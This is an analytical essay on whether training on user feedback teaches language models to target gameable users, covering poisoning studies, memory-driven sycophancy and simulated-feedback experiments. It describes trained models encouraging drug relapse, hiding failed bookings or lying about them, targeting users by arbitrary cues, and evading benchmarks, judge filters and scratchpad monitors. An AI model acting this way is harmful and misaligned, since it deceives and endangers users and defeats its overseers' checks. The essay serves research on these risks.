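The main weakness of the argument is that a model trained on averaged updates can still behave differently with different users. The same weights produce Python for a programmer and a bedtime story for a parent, and the programmer's ratings have little effect on what the model learns about stories. Training can likewise teach the model to treat types of user differently, as long as something in the conversation reveals the type.

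Suppose 2% of users are gameable. A harmful reply, such as telling someone that their doctor is wrong, earns a score of 1 from them and −1 from everyone else, compared with an ordinary reply. If the model gives it to everyone, the average change in score is

0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96,

so training will suppress the reply, as the dilution argument predicts. Now suppose that a cue in the conversation, perhaps a certain way of describing one's troubles, appears with 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. If the model gives the harmful reply only when it meets the cue, the average change is

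0.02 × 0.90 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.018 − 0.0098 = +0.0082.

The average gain across all users is small only because most of them never get the harmful reply. Among those who do, 65% are gameable and the average gain is about 0.295, which is a substantial reward for giving the reply. With 1.2 billion users, about 33 million would receive it, including nearly 12 million who aren't gameable.

More generally, let p be the share of gameable users, t the share of them who show the cue, and f the share of other users who show it by mistake (the false-positive rate). If the reply gains G with gameable users and loses L with others, targeting pays when

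p·t·G > (1 − p)·f·L.

In the example, the gain disappears once f exceeds about 1.8%. If other users disliked the reply three times as much, that limit would be about 0.6%. The limit also falls as the group gets rarer. This table shows the limit for a cue that catches 90% of the group, when gains and losses are equal.

| Gameable share of users | Highest false-positive rate at which targeting pays |
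|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% |
| One person in 1.2 billion | About 1 in 1.3 billion |

The condition for targeting to be rewarded doesn't depend on the number of users, N. ChatGPT's twelvefold growth since 2023 cut each person's share of the feedback to a twelfth, assuming equal shares, but it didn't make targeting a fixed percentage of users less rewarding. The same condition applies to an individual, who is a group of one, but individuals are very hard to target because the model needs a cue precise enough to single out one person.

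A large user base makes a cue easier to learn. In the example, the average gain of 0.295 would be about three times its standard error after 95 rated trials of the harmful reply on people who show the cue. If the model tries the reply in 1% of conversations with such people, and users rate 1% of answers, collecting those 95 ratings would take about 34 million conversations across all users. With 1.2 billion people each having one conversation a week, that is less than 3% of a week's traffic. A product with 100,000 weekly users would need more than six years.

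This calculation makes targeting look easier than it is by assuming the cue is known, when training has to find it among the many features of a conversation. Models did find such cues in simulations by Williams and colleagues when only 2% of users were gameable, but the researchers had put the cues in the simulations.

### Cues in real preference data

In real data, the reward for agreeing with people depends on who they are and what they have said. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people choose between answers. For each, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public site vote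 on answers; and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

On average, people reward agreement only weakly, and often in cases where the user is right. But this varies a lot. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user signalled little openness to disagreement. A model can detect that signal, so it could in principle learn to agree more with people who give it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices to test this.

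They did test how 14 existing models respond to the signal, using messages written for invented users. When the user seemed closed to disagreement, the models failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging in 34.2% of cases, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open. Some of this gap may come from the measurement, because the automated grader also used the openness label to judge whether agreement was appropriate. Also, someone who dislikes being contradicted isn't necessarily gameable.

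It is also unclear whether user feedback taught the models this difference. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on scores from automated judges, without user feedback. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with rubrics that emphasised these values and 36.9% with rubrics that emphasised their opposites. A model could therefore still be too agreeable even if developers removed all user feedback.

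### A formal limit on one person's influence

Differential privacy turns the intuition behind dilution into a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks all of Nadia's data. The procedure is ε-differentially private at the level of users if, for any such pair and any set S of possible trained models,

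P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The smaller ε is, the less difference one person can make. Developers can keep ε small by capping how far each person's data can move the weights and then adding random noise. The cap has to apply to each person rather than to each conversation, because otherwise the limit for someone with a thousand conversations could weaken from ε to 1,000ε.

With ε = 0.1, an outcome that has a 1% chance without Nadia's data has at most a 1.1% chance with it. This applies to any outcome, including the model learning to flatter people who write like her. The limit holds however unusual her data are and however strongly she feels, which the simple calculation of shares doesn't guarantee.

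Adding one person's data multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so adding k people's data multiplies it by at most e^(kε). In the same example, 20 people could raise the 1% chance to as much as 7.4%. For 50 people the formula gives 148%, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. The guarantee in this example therefore doesn't limit the influence of a group as large as 2% of ChatGPT's users, which is 24 million people. Practical versions of the guarantee also allow a small probability of failure, which grows with the size of the group.

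The bound has to weaken in this way, because a procedure that hid the influence of every large group couldn't learn anything useful from its users. Targeting a type of user is the kind of broad pattern that differential privacy preserves. Suppose a developer published only the total gain from the harmful reply in the example, which is 0.0082 × 1.2 billion, or about 9.8 million. One person can change that total by at most 1, so random noise with a standard deviation of about 14 is enough for ε = 0.1, which is negligible in a total of that size. Training a large network needs much more noise than releasing one number, and that noise may hide rarer patterns, but a pattern that millions of people share is the last one it would hide.

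The guarantee also covers only how Nadia's data affect the model. Even if she has never rated an answer, she will get the harmful reply if she shows a cue that the model learned from other people.

### How few examples can change a model

Experiments with deliberately harmful training data test whether a small share of the data has only a small effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added a fixed number of documents designed to make a model produce nonsense after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 of these documents but failed with 100.

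The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. If the attack's success depended on the documents' share of the training text, the largest model should have been much harder to alter. In another experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a similar behaviour, so later data can undo some of the effect.

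In a comparable test with feedback, Hillel and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters on ordinary ratings mixed with ratings from a simulated malicious user, who could write prompts and rate the answers but couldn't write the answers. On multiple-choice questions about financial news, the model picked the false claim 34% of the time without the malicious ratings and 73% of the time after training on 100 malicious ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones. Their explanation is that the malicious ratings all push the weights in the same direction, while the ordinary ones are mostly about other things and so don't counteract them. For the same reason, the programmer's ratings don't dilute the effect of the ratings on bedtime stories.

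The effect was weaker when the models had to answer in their own words. After the attack, models wrote insecure code in 60% of solutions. But in the other two areas, false financial news and facts about an invented animal, they mostly went back to their original answers unless the number of malicious ratings was very high. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. The training method also mattered. Hillel and colleagues describe a second method's results as comparable, but they report 11% on multiple-choice questions about the invented animal, versus 51% to 65% with the first.

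Both studies used deliberately consistent data, and neither tampered with the user ratings of a deployed assistant, whose developer may filter out suspicious ones. Ordinary users don't coordinate, but if many gameable users independently reward the same sort of reply in the same sort of conversation, their ratings may be consistent enough to have a similar effect. This is an inference from the attacks, and natural feedback is noisier. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that a tiny share of the data must have only a tiny effect on behaviour, at least when the rest of the data has little bearing on that behaviour.

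### Adapting to one person without training

An assistant can also adapt to a person while its weights stay the same. Memory features save facts about a user or condense past conversations into a profile, then insert this text into the prompt before the next question. Other users' data don't dilute this text. Adapting this way is itself a small self-induced shift, because the assistant's earlier answers influence what the user tells it, which becomes part of its later input.

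Jain and colleagues used their students' conversations, which averaged 90 queries each, to test whether information about a user makes models more agreeable. They asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from each student's history, and had another model judge whether the answers were too agreeable. Adding a memory profile increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the profile made no significant difference, but the full conversation history increased agreement by 25%. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1, so more information about a user doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

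The students also rated how closely political explanations from two of the models matched their own views. These ratings rose only when the model could infer the student's views from the conversation, and the increase was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

Models can become more agreeable even without learning about the person. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more. Jain suggests in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. But in their larger test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long run of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 percentage points.

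The test paired each of 3,298 messages with a one-paragraph profile of the invented user who supposedly wrote it. When the profile came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The profiles were tidier than real memories, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often the problem occurs in use.

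Memory also weakens the dilution argument. An assistant can tailor its answers to Nadia even if its shared weights store nothing about her. The weights only need to encode a general rule, such as "agree with the beliefs recorded in the user's profile". If developers train on ratings of personalised answers, and people tend to like answers that follow this rule, averaging over a billion users will strengthen it because it works on so many of them. The privacy guarantee doesn't prevent this either, since it limits what the weights can learn from one person but not how the assistant uses the text in that person's prompt.

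A developer could also fine-tune a model for each user. This takes less compute if the developer trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the shared model. Dilution across users would then offer no protection, because each user would supply all the feedback for their own adapter.

The cost of serving these adapters makes this unlikely for the largest assistants. Companies keep their hardware busy by sending each request to any free machine, but only a machine with Nadia's adapter loaded can answer her properly. Her requests would have to wait for particular machines, or the company would have to keep moving adapters between them. Storage is a smaller problem. At an assumed 20 megabytes each, adapters for 1.2 billion people would take up 24 petabytes.

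Users' experience of ChatGPT's expanded memory in 2025 is also evidence against personal weights. The feature recalled a detail from another conversation either fully or not at all, as one would expect if the system was looking up text. But the argument that personal weights cost too much would be weaker with better software for serving many adapters on one shared model. It also applies less to a product with a few thousand customers who each pay a lot.

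### Which parts of the argument survive

The dilution argument's conclusion that shared weights won't learn to target an individual holds up better than its reasoning. Other people's feedback may not cancel Nadia's, but she gives too little for training to learn what works on her in particular. If she used the assistant as often as the students in the study by Jain and colleagues, she would send about 2,300 queries a year. If she rated 1% of the answers, she would take about four years to give the 95 ratings needed in the earlier example, even if every rated answer was a trial of the harmful reply. The developer would have replaced the model several times by then. A person who sends hundreds of consistent ratings on one narrow subject may well change what the model says about it, but that is the user influencing the model rather than being targeted by it.

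Averaging over millions of users does not protect types of user from targeting, because training pools the data of each type's members without their knowing it. A type is safer if it is rare or hard to recognise, or if the reply that works on its members greatly annoys everyone else.

The argument is even weaker against rewarded shift that affects every user. Suppose a style of answer makes each person who gets it rate later answers higher by h. Each person's ratings are only 1/N of the average, but a model with that style raises the ratings of all N people, so the average rises by h however large N is. Ordinary updates may still fail to reward the style, regardless of the number of users, because they credit each answer only with its own rating.

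Averaging over many users does make it harder for an outer loop to find a shift that affects only a few of them. Suppose a variant in an A/B test has learned to make the 2.8% of users who show the cue more dependent, which raises their retention by 5 percentage points. Overall retention rises by 0.14 points. In a test with a million people per variant and a retention rate of around 60%, that is only twice the standard error, and ordinary differences in quality between variants could easily be larger. If one user in a thousand showed the cue, the rise would be 0.005 points, which the test could not detect. But averaging protects users only if the company chooses variants by their overall average. If it compares variants separately for its heaviest users, and those are the people who have become dependent, the measured effect will be close to the full 5 points.

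## Experiments that train language models on simulated user feedback

Targeting certain users can increase a model's reward in theory, but training has to discover which users to target and what works on them. Williams and colleagues tested whether this happens in a paper released as a preprint in November 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and in some runs only 2% of those users were gameable. The models learned which users to target and what worked on them, and two obvious countermeasures did not reliably stop the harmful behaviour.

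### How the training loop works

The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write about 128,000 opening situations, such as a message from a man who is struggling to quit smoking. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The current version of the assistant replies to a fresh sample of situations.
2. A second model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest play no part in training.
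4. An update makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

The rating in step 2 is an average. If P(k) is the probability that the simulated user gives the rating k, the reward for a reply is

R = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

If a simulated user is equally likely to rate a conversation 6 or 8, its rating is the average, 7. The researchers ranked conversations by these averages because models were very bad at following instructions to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, as real users do.

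The update in step 4 uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad, the kind of feedback that products usually collect, while many other methods need two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. An earlier version of the experiment used a method that trains only on the best conversations. It gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the choice of KTO doesn't seem to explain the findings.

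Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then evaluated the version with the highest average rating, since a developer who tracks overall user satisfaction would probably choose that one.

### What the models learned when every user was gameable

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already had safety training. The model rarely gave harmful replies at first, and it could discover better-rated replies only through random variation in its own answers. Williams and colleagues therefore didn't assume it would find the harmful replies that earned better ratings.

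They built four simulated settings, which they call environments. This table shows what happened when all the users in each one were gameable.

| Environment | What earns high ratings | What the model learned | Average rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as going back to drugs | To encourage the wish | 4.30 → 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | Not mentioning that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or stall | 2.91 → 8.28 |
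| Action-advice | The user trying something risky and enjoying it | To play down the risks | 8.35 → 9.50 |
| Political-questions | Agreeing with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | 6.76 → 9.62 |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take a little heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained model told him it was a great idea. In the action-advice setting, it suggested that a transplant patient could skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.

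The researchers wrote the reward for harm into the simulation. In conversations about overspending, for example, they told the rating model that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. They found that a simple training method quickly discovers such a reward, even when the reward conflicts with the chatbot's earlier safety training.

The booking environment also made deception easy for the model to discover. The assistant's instructions stated that users can't see error messages, so they won't know about an error unless the assistant mentions it. The instructions also told it not to give ticket details after a failed search, but the trained model invented them anyway.

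Some of what the models learned carried over to other environments. The model trained on action-advice scored 7.68 in booking-assistance and consistently lied about bookings there. The therapy-trained model scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as high as the model trained on them. But training on bookings or politics did little to raise ratings in other environments.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so greater size did not prevent it within this range. The researchers tuned these runs less carefully and regard the results as a lower bound.

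### Targeting when only 2% of users are gameable

Many people in a therapy-like conversation would prefer a hard truth to bad advice. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users, who reward bad advice, with others who wanted the chatbot to discourage the harmful behaviour. They tested several proportions in therapy-talk, down to 2% gameable users.

The assistant could tell the two groups apart by a short profile of the user, labelled as its memory of earlier conversations. The character traits Claude had written into the profiles implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot therapist, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions.

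To illustrate the result, the researchers gave the model two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The profiles and messages differed only in two character traits. The model encouraged the independent Mateo to explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should yell at them more often.

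The ratings show how training on a mixed population differs from training on gameable users alone.

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with 100% gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The model trained only on gameable users gave everyone the same kind of reply, which other users hated. The model trained on the 2% mix pleased both groups more than the original did. It gained about half as much with gameable users as the model trained on them alone, so it probably hadn't learned to exploit them as fully. However, in the preprint by Williams and colleagues, the harmful behaviour shows little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrinks.

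A developer would have trouble noticing this from the average rating. If 2% of users are gameable, the figures in the table imply that the average rating rises from 6.74 to 7.13. Only 0.04 points of that increase come from gameable users, and the rest comes from ordinary users who like the new model better.

### Removing the word "gullible"

An obvious objection is that the profiles gave the answer away. If the model reads that a user is gullible, it hardly needs to discover who is gameable. After reviewers suggested follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues tried four other ways of distinguishing the groups:

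- **An arbitrary trait.** The profiles of gameable users mentioned red objects, such as a lucky red armband, and those of other users mentioned blue ones. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles.
- **Clear differences in the message.** There was no profile, but gameable users wrote as though they wanted permission. The model again learned faster than with the original profiles.
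- **Subtle differences in the message.** The model struggled to tell the groups apart from one message, but did better after seeing the user's response to its first reply.
- **Identical openings.** The groups differed only in how they responded during the conversation. The model learned the harmful behaviour easily but often misjudged which kind of user it was dealing with.

The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful. The success with colours is good evidence that training can teach a model to use any reliable cue, even one unrelated to vulnerability.

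Half the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable, which matters most for the weaker cues. With identical openings, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users. (The published paper gives the same figures for the subtle messages.) The ratings in the table suggest that a harmful reply gains 4.3 points with a gameable user and loses 5.4 with anyone else. At those values, a model with these rates of harm would gain an average of 1.6 points per user from harmful replies to gameable users and lose 0.5 from harmful replies to the others. If only 2% of users were gameable, it would gain 0.06 and lose 1.05.

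If 2% of users were gameable, then, a model that made so many mistakes would lose more reward than it gained. If it gave the harmful reply to 75% of gameable users, it would have to give it to fewer than about 1.2% of the others to gain more reward than it lost. Williams and colleagues also expect these rates to change with the proportion of gameable users. Their evidence that a model can target a small minority therefore comes from profiles that labelled people clearly, and it is uncertain whether a model could do the same with the vaguer signals in ordinary messages. The profiles that real assistants keep in memory are unlikely to label people so clearly.

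### Adding safety data

The first countermeasure was to continue safety training alongside the training on user feedback. The researchers took two public datasets of human preferences about safe and helpful answers, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each comparison into a good and a bad example for KTO. In some runs, these examples made up 75% of the training data.

This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, whichever dataset they used. One likely reason is that the added examples were mostly about other things, which is also how Hillel and colleagues explained why ordinary ratings failed to cancel malicious ones.

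### Filtering the training data

The second countermeasure used a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to identify harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the better ones were not additive.

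Filtering with a judge failed in two different ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were much milder. The model still learned to behave harmfully. Williams and colleagues conclude that borderline conversations that the judge considered harmless were enough to teach it. This makes sense because the training ranks conversations against each other. If a slightly indulgent reply always beats a slightly firmer one, each update pushes the model towards indulgence, even when neither reply is bad enough to remove.

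In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed much of the bad behaviour. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking. In one conversation, a user wanted a film festival pass but was a little worried about reading subtitles. When the ticket search failed, the model trained with a filter did not mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass.

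This is arguably worse than the lie, because a person with a false booking will eventually find out, while someone who decides not to go may never suspect a problem. The researchers had expected filtering to work here. The judge's input included the failed search, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

The problem may lie partly in the filter's prompt. GPT-4o-mini was also used to measure the results, with a separate prompt that asked specifically whether the assistant was nudging the user not to book. With that prompt, it could detect behaviour that it had let through as a filter. A developer could add the same question to the filter, but only after discovering the trick, and the assistant might then learn another one in training.

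The results are more encouraging for a filter that checks replies before users see them. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it would have blocked most of the worst replies the model had learned to produce. It would have helped much less in the other two environments.

### Why standard tests missed the targeting

Williams and colleagues also tested the trained models on three public benchmarks. One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether the model's feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution becomes more positive when the user claims to like it. The third measures how often at least one of the model's 25 completions of an unfinished sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

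| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, 100% gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The paper emphasises how little the scores changed, but the model trained entirely on gameable users did about 50% worse on two of the tests, which might have led a careful developer to investigate. The model that targeted 2% of users is harder to detect, because its scores were slightly better than before training. The benchmark prompts contain no sign of a gameable user, so they never trigger the harmful behaviour. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor and usually worry about attackers planting one, but here ordinary optimisation of user ratings produced it.

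The model trained with safety data had the best benchmark scores of the four but remained harmful in therapy-talk. Safety training had improved its answers to benchmark-style questions without removing what it had learned about these users. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have chosen this model as the safest.

A judge model can detect overt harm if it is given replies to the kinds of users the assistant trained on. Normally only the developer has the training conversations, so outside testers would have to guess which user cues trigger harmful replies.

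Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. The researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its goals in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In an extreme test, its notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. The model still usually recommended the drug, and advised against it in only one of 20 attempts. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning.

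Training never used the scratchpad, so it didn't directly reward these justifications. In a few cases the model wrote openly about exploiting the user, but a monitor that looked only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of the harm. The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

### Immediate approval or a change in the user?

These experiments are strong evidence that training can teach a model to target people for immediate approval, but much weaker evidence that it will reward a model for changing people. Each conversation begins with a new simulated user, and the researchers never reused an opening situation within a run. No user returns in the next round with different tastes, more trust in the assistant or a greater need for reassurance. Mateo, a gullible simulated user, rewards flattery from the start, so the model only has to recognise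 that he is gullible.

Williams and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They considered calling the behaviour "feedback tampering", but thought that term fits deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing what someone values. They chose "feedback gaming" because their models exploit flaws in the way users already give ratings.

Action-advice is a partial exception. Its users begin undecided, the assistant's first reply affects whether they take the harmful action, and those who take it tend to rate the next reply higher. Since the reward covers both replies, training favours advice that changes what the user does and feels. This is a small case of rewarded influence, limited to one conversation. The researchers also scripted the harmful action to be a good experience every time.

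Longer conversations would have been a better test of whether training rewards slower kinds of influence, but the main runs used only one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with the short conversations. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of their method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves. That prediction is reasonable and fits the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, but this experiment is not evidence for it, or for the safety of long-horizon training.

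### How realistic the feedback is

Several features of the simulation probably made gaming easier to learn than it would be in a real product. The booking tool always failed. User ratings were the only reward except in the runs with added safety data, whereas developers of large assistants combine many signals. Gameable users were also consistent because each was instructed to want validation, while a real person might welcome flattery one day and resent it the next.

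The rule for choosing training examples may also have given the minority more influence. If it ranked all users together, it used only 12.5% of the conversations, half as thumbs-up and half as thumbs-down. A 2% minority could then supply up to 32% of either set. Gameable users rated the original model's sensible advice much lower than other users did, so they may have been heavily over-represented among the thumbs-down from the first round. Real feedback could have a similar bias if dissatisfied people are more likely to rate an answer, but this isn't guaranteed.

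Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They reply mainly that they wanted to show such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is. They also argue that the simulated feedback only has to resemble that of a small minority of users, because 2% was enough. People may reward bad replies because they like validation, because the harm comes later, or because they can't see what the assistant did. Some may do it deliberately to corrupt the model.

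This reply is convincing about the size of the group, but less so about how consistent and identifiable its members would be, since the 2% in the experiment were clearly labeled and gave very regular ratings. A real minority of the same size might be too varied for a model to learn a single rule about it.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulated human feedback already plays a part in training leading models, so experiments with simulated users resemble real training in this respect. If a developer's simulated users reward flattery, a model could learn to flatter before it interacts with real users. The model would then be gaming its feedback without having shifted its user base, at least until people began to respond to the flattery.

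### Evidence from human evaluators and later work

Williams and colleagues didn't test their models on real people, because repeatedly releasing the models and collecting ratings would have been expensive and, in settings such as addiction, possibly unethical. For human evidence they point to a study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right, though no one set out to train the models to deceive.

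This result makes it harder to dismiss gaming as a quirk of simulated users, but it concerns a milder problem. The evaluators misjudged whether an answer was correct, which is very different from rewarding a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. The result also doesn't show models targeting particular people, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will rate it and can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general.

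Williams and colleagues regard the human results as a conservative estimate of what would happen with user feedback, since users reveal much more about themselves. That seems right for targeting but is less clear for gaming overall, because users often know things that a paid evaluator doesn't, such as whether the advice worked or whether the restaurant had their booking.

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no replication of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, though one search can't rule one out. The closest later work it found was *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which is about the misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. El and Zou describe growing support for improving language models with simulated users, so the risk of models gaming a simulator may become more relevant.

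A 27-billion-parameter model trained on user ratings, as in the original experiments, differs greatly from a leading assistant trained on many signals at once. A more capable model might recognise vulnerable people from weaker cues, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. Other rewards could reduce the gain from gaming the ratings, or barely affect it if they rarely apply to personal conversations. A replication would be most informative if it kept the share of gameable users at 2% while making the ratings noisier and removing the labels from the profiles.

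## What developers disclose about their training data and commercial incentives

How closely a commercial assistant resembles the models in these experiments depends on how much of its training signal comes from users. Developers publish the kinds of data they use, but almost never the proportions. As a result, most of the evidence that user feedback plays a small part is indirect, and the most detailed account of it playing a large part comes from journalists.

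### What the public filings contain

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to summarise their training data under 12 headings. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies list public information, synthetic data (generated by a model or program), and data from business partners, human evaluators and users who haven't opted out, but neither identifies a specific dataset.

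These categories are too broad to show how users influence training. A user's thumbs-up and programming question both count as data from users, even if a program grades the answers to the question and the user's opinion isn't used.

The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must cover user data and synthetic data, but it gives the amount of training content only in broad ranges, partly to protect trade secrets. Enforcement began in August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since listed 80 summaries and 46 other models that seem to need one. It gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark both got C and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C, but Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, got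 A and A+. The lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), criticises vague wording, including in the sections on synthetic data.

OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, and it said the same of GPT-5.5 in July. This bears on self-induced shift because it means Astra didn't inherit, through its weights, whatever older models had learned about influencing users, although its training data or methods could still have carried some of it over. The summary also covers all later releases of Astra, so readers can't tell from it whether an update relied more on user feedback than the first version did.

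The clearest figure for user-derived data comes from a much narrower product. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent trained the code-completion model in its CodeBuddy tool on 50,000 examples of code that programmers had left in their files. This table lists that figure alongside what other developers have said.

| Developer | Sources of post-training data or feedback | Interval between updates from users | Stated share from users |
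|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model answers written by people and by other models, user ratings and comparisons, reinforcement learning for reasoning | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | User data with an opt-out, human evaluators, synthetic data | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Cursor (Composer) | Simulated coding tasks, users' reactions | As little as five hours | No figure, but simulated tasks are the primary source |
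| Tencent (CodeBuddy) | Code that users kept or wrote | Undisclosed | 50,000 examples, the whole of the main dataset |

### Does curated data dominate?

Several researchers say that developers mostly train models on data collected outside deployment. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that post-training "primarily depends on static corpora of expert-annotated data", by which they mean questions with checkable answers, fixed demonstrations, and ratings that developers collect outside ordinary conversations. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) call offline training the prevailing approach and say that it leaves experience from deployment "entirely unexploited". Cursor's engineers described their competitors similarly in 2025.

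These researchers work at Meta, Microsoft and Cursor and should know what is normal in the industry. But each group was introducing a way to learn from live use, so each had a reason to stress the contrast with normal practice, and none gave a figure. "Entirely unexploited" is also too strong, because OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach its models how to behave.

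Most post-training examples for a leading assistant probably come from curated sources or checkable tasks, especially now that developers put so much effort into reasoning and coding. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, for example, describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. However, outsiders can't check the proportions, and a small overall share for user feedback would be less reassuring than it sounds.

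### Why the overall share can mislead

In the earlier example about praise, users' taste was 1 + 0.5θ, where θ is the amount of praise in the assistant's answers, and retraining on users' taste alone took θ from 1 to 2. Suppose the developer now gets only a fraction w of its evidence about praise from users. The rest comes from a fixed set of ratings by people whose taste is 1. Each round of retraining then gives

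θ_{t+1} = (1 − w) × 1 + w(1 + 0.5θ_t) = 1 + 0.5wθ_t,

which settles at 1/(1 − 0.5w). If users supply 20% of the evidence, praise levels off at 1.11 instead of 2. The fixed ratings prevent most of the drift.

The fraction that matters, though, is users' share of the evidence *about praise*. If 90,000 of 100,000 training examples are mathematics and coding problems that have no bearing on praise, and 8,000 of the other 10,000 come from users, then users supply 8% of all the examples but 80% of the evidence about praise, and praise levels off at 1.67. The developer could still truthfully report that 92% of its data was curated.

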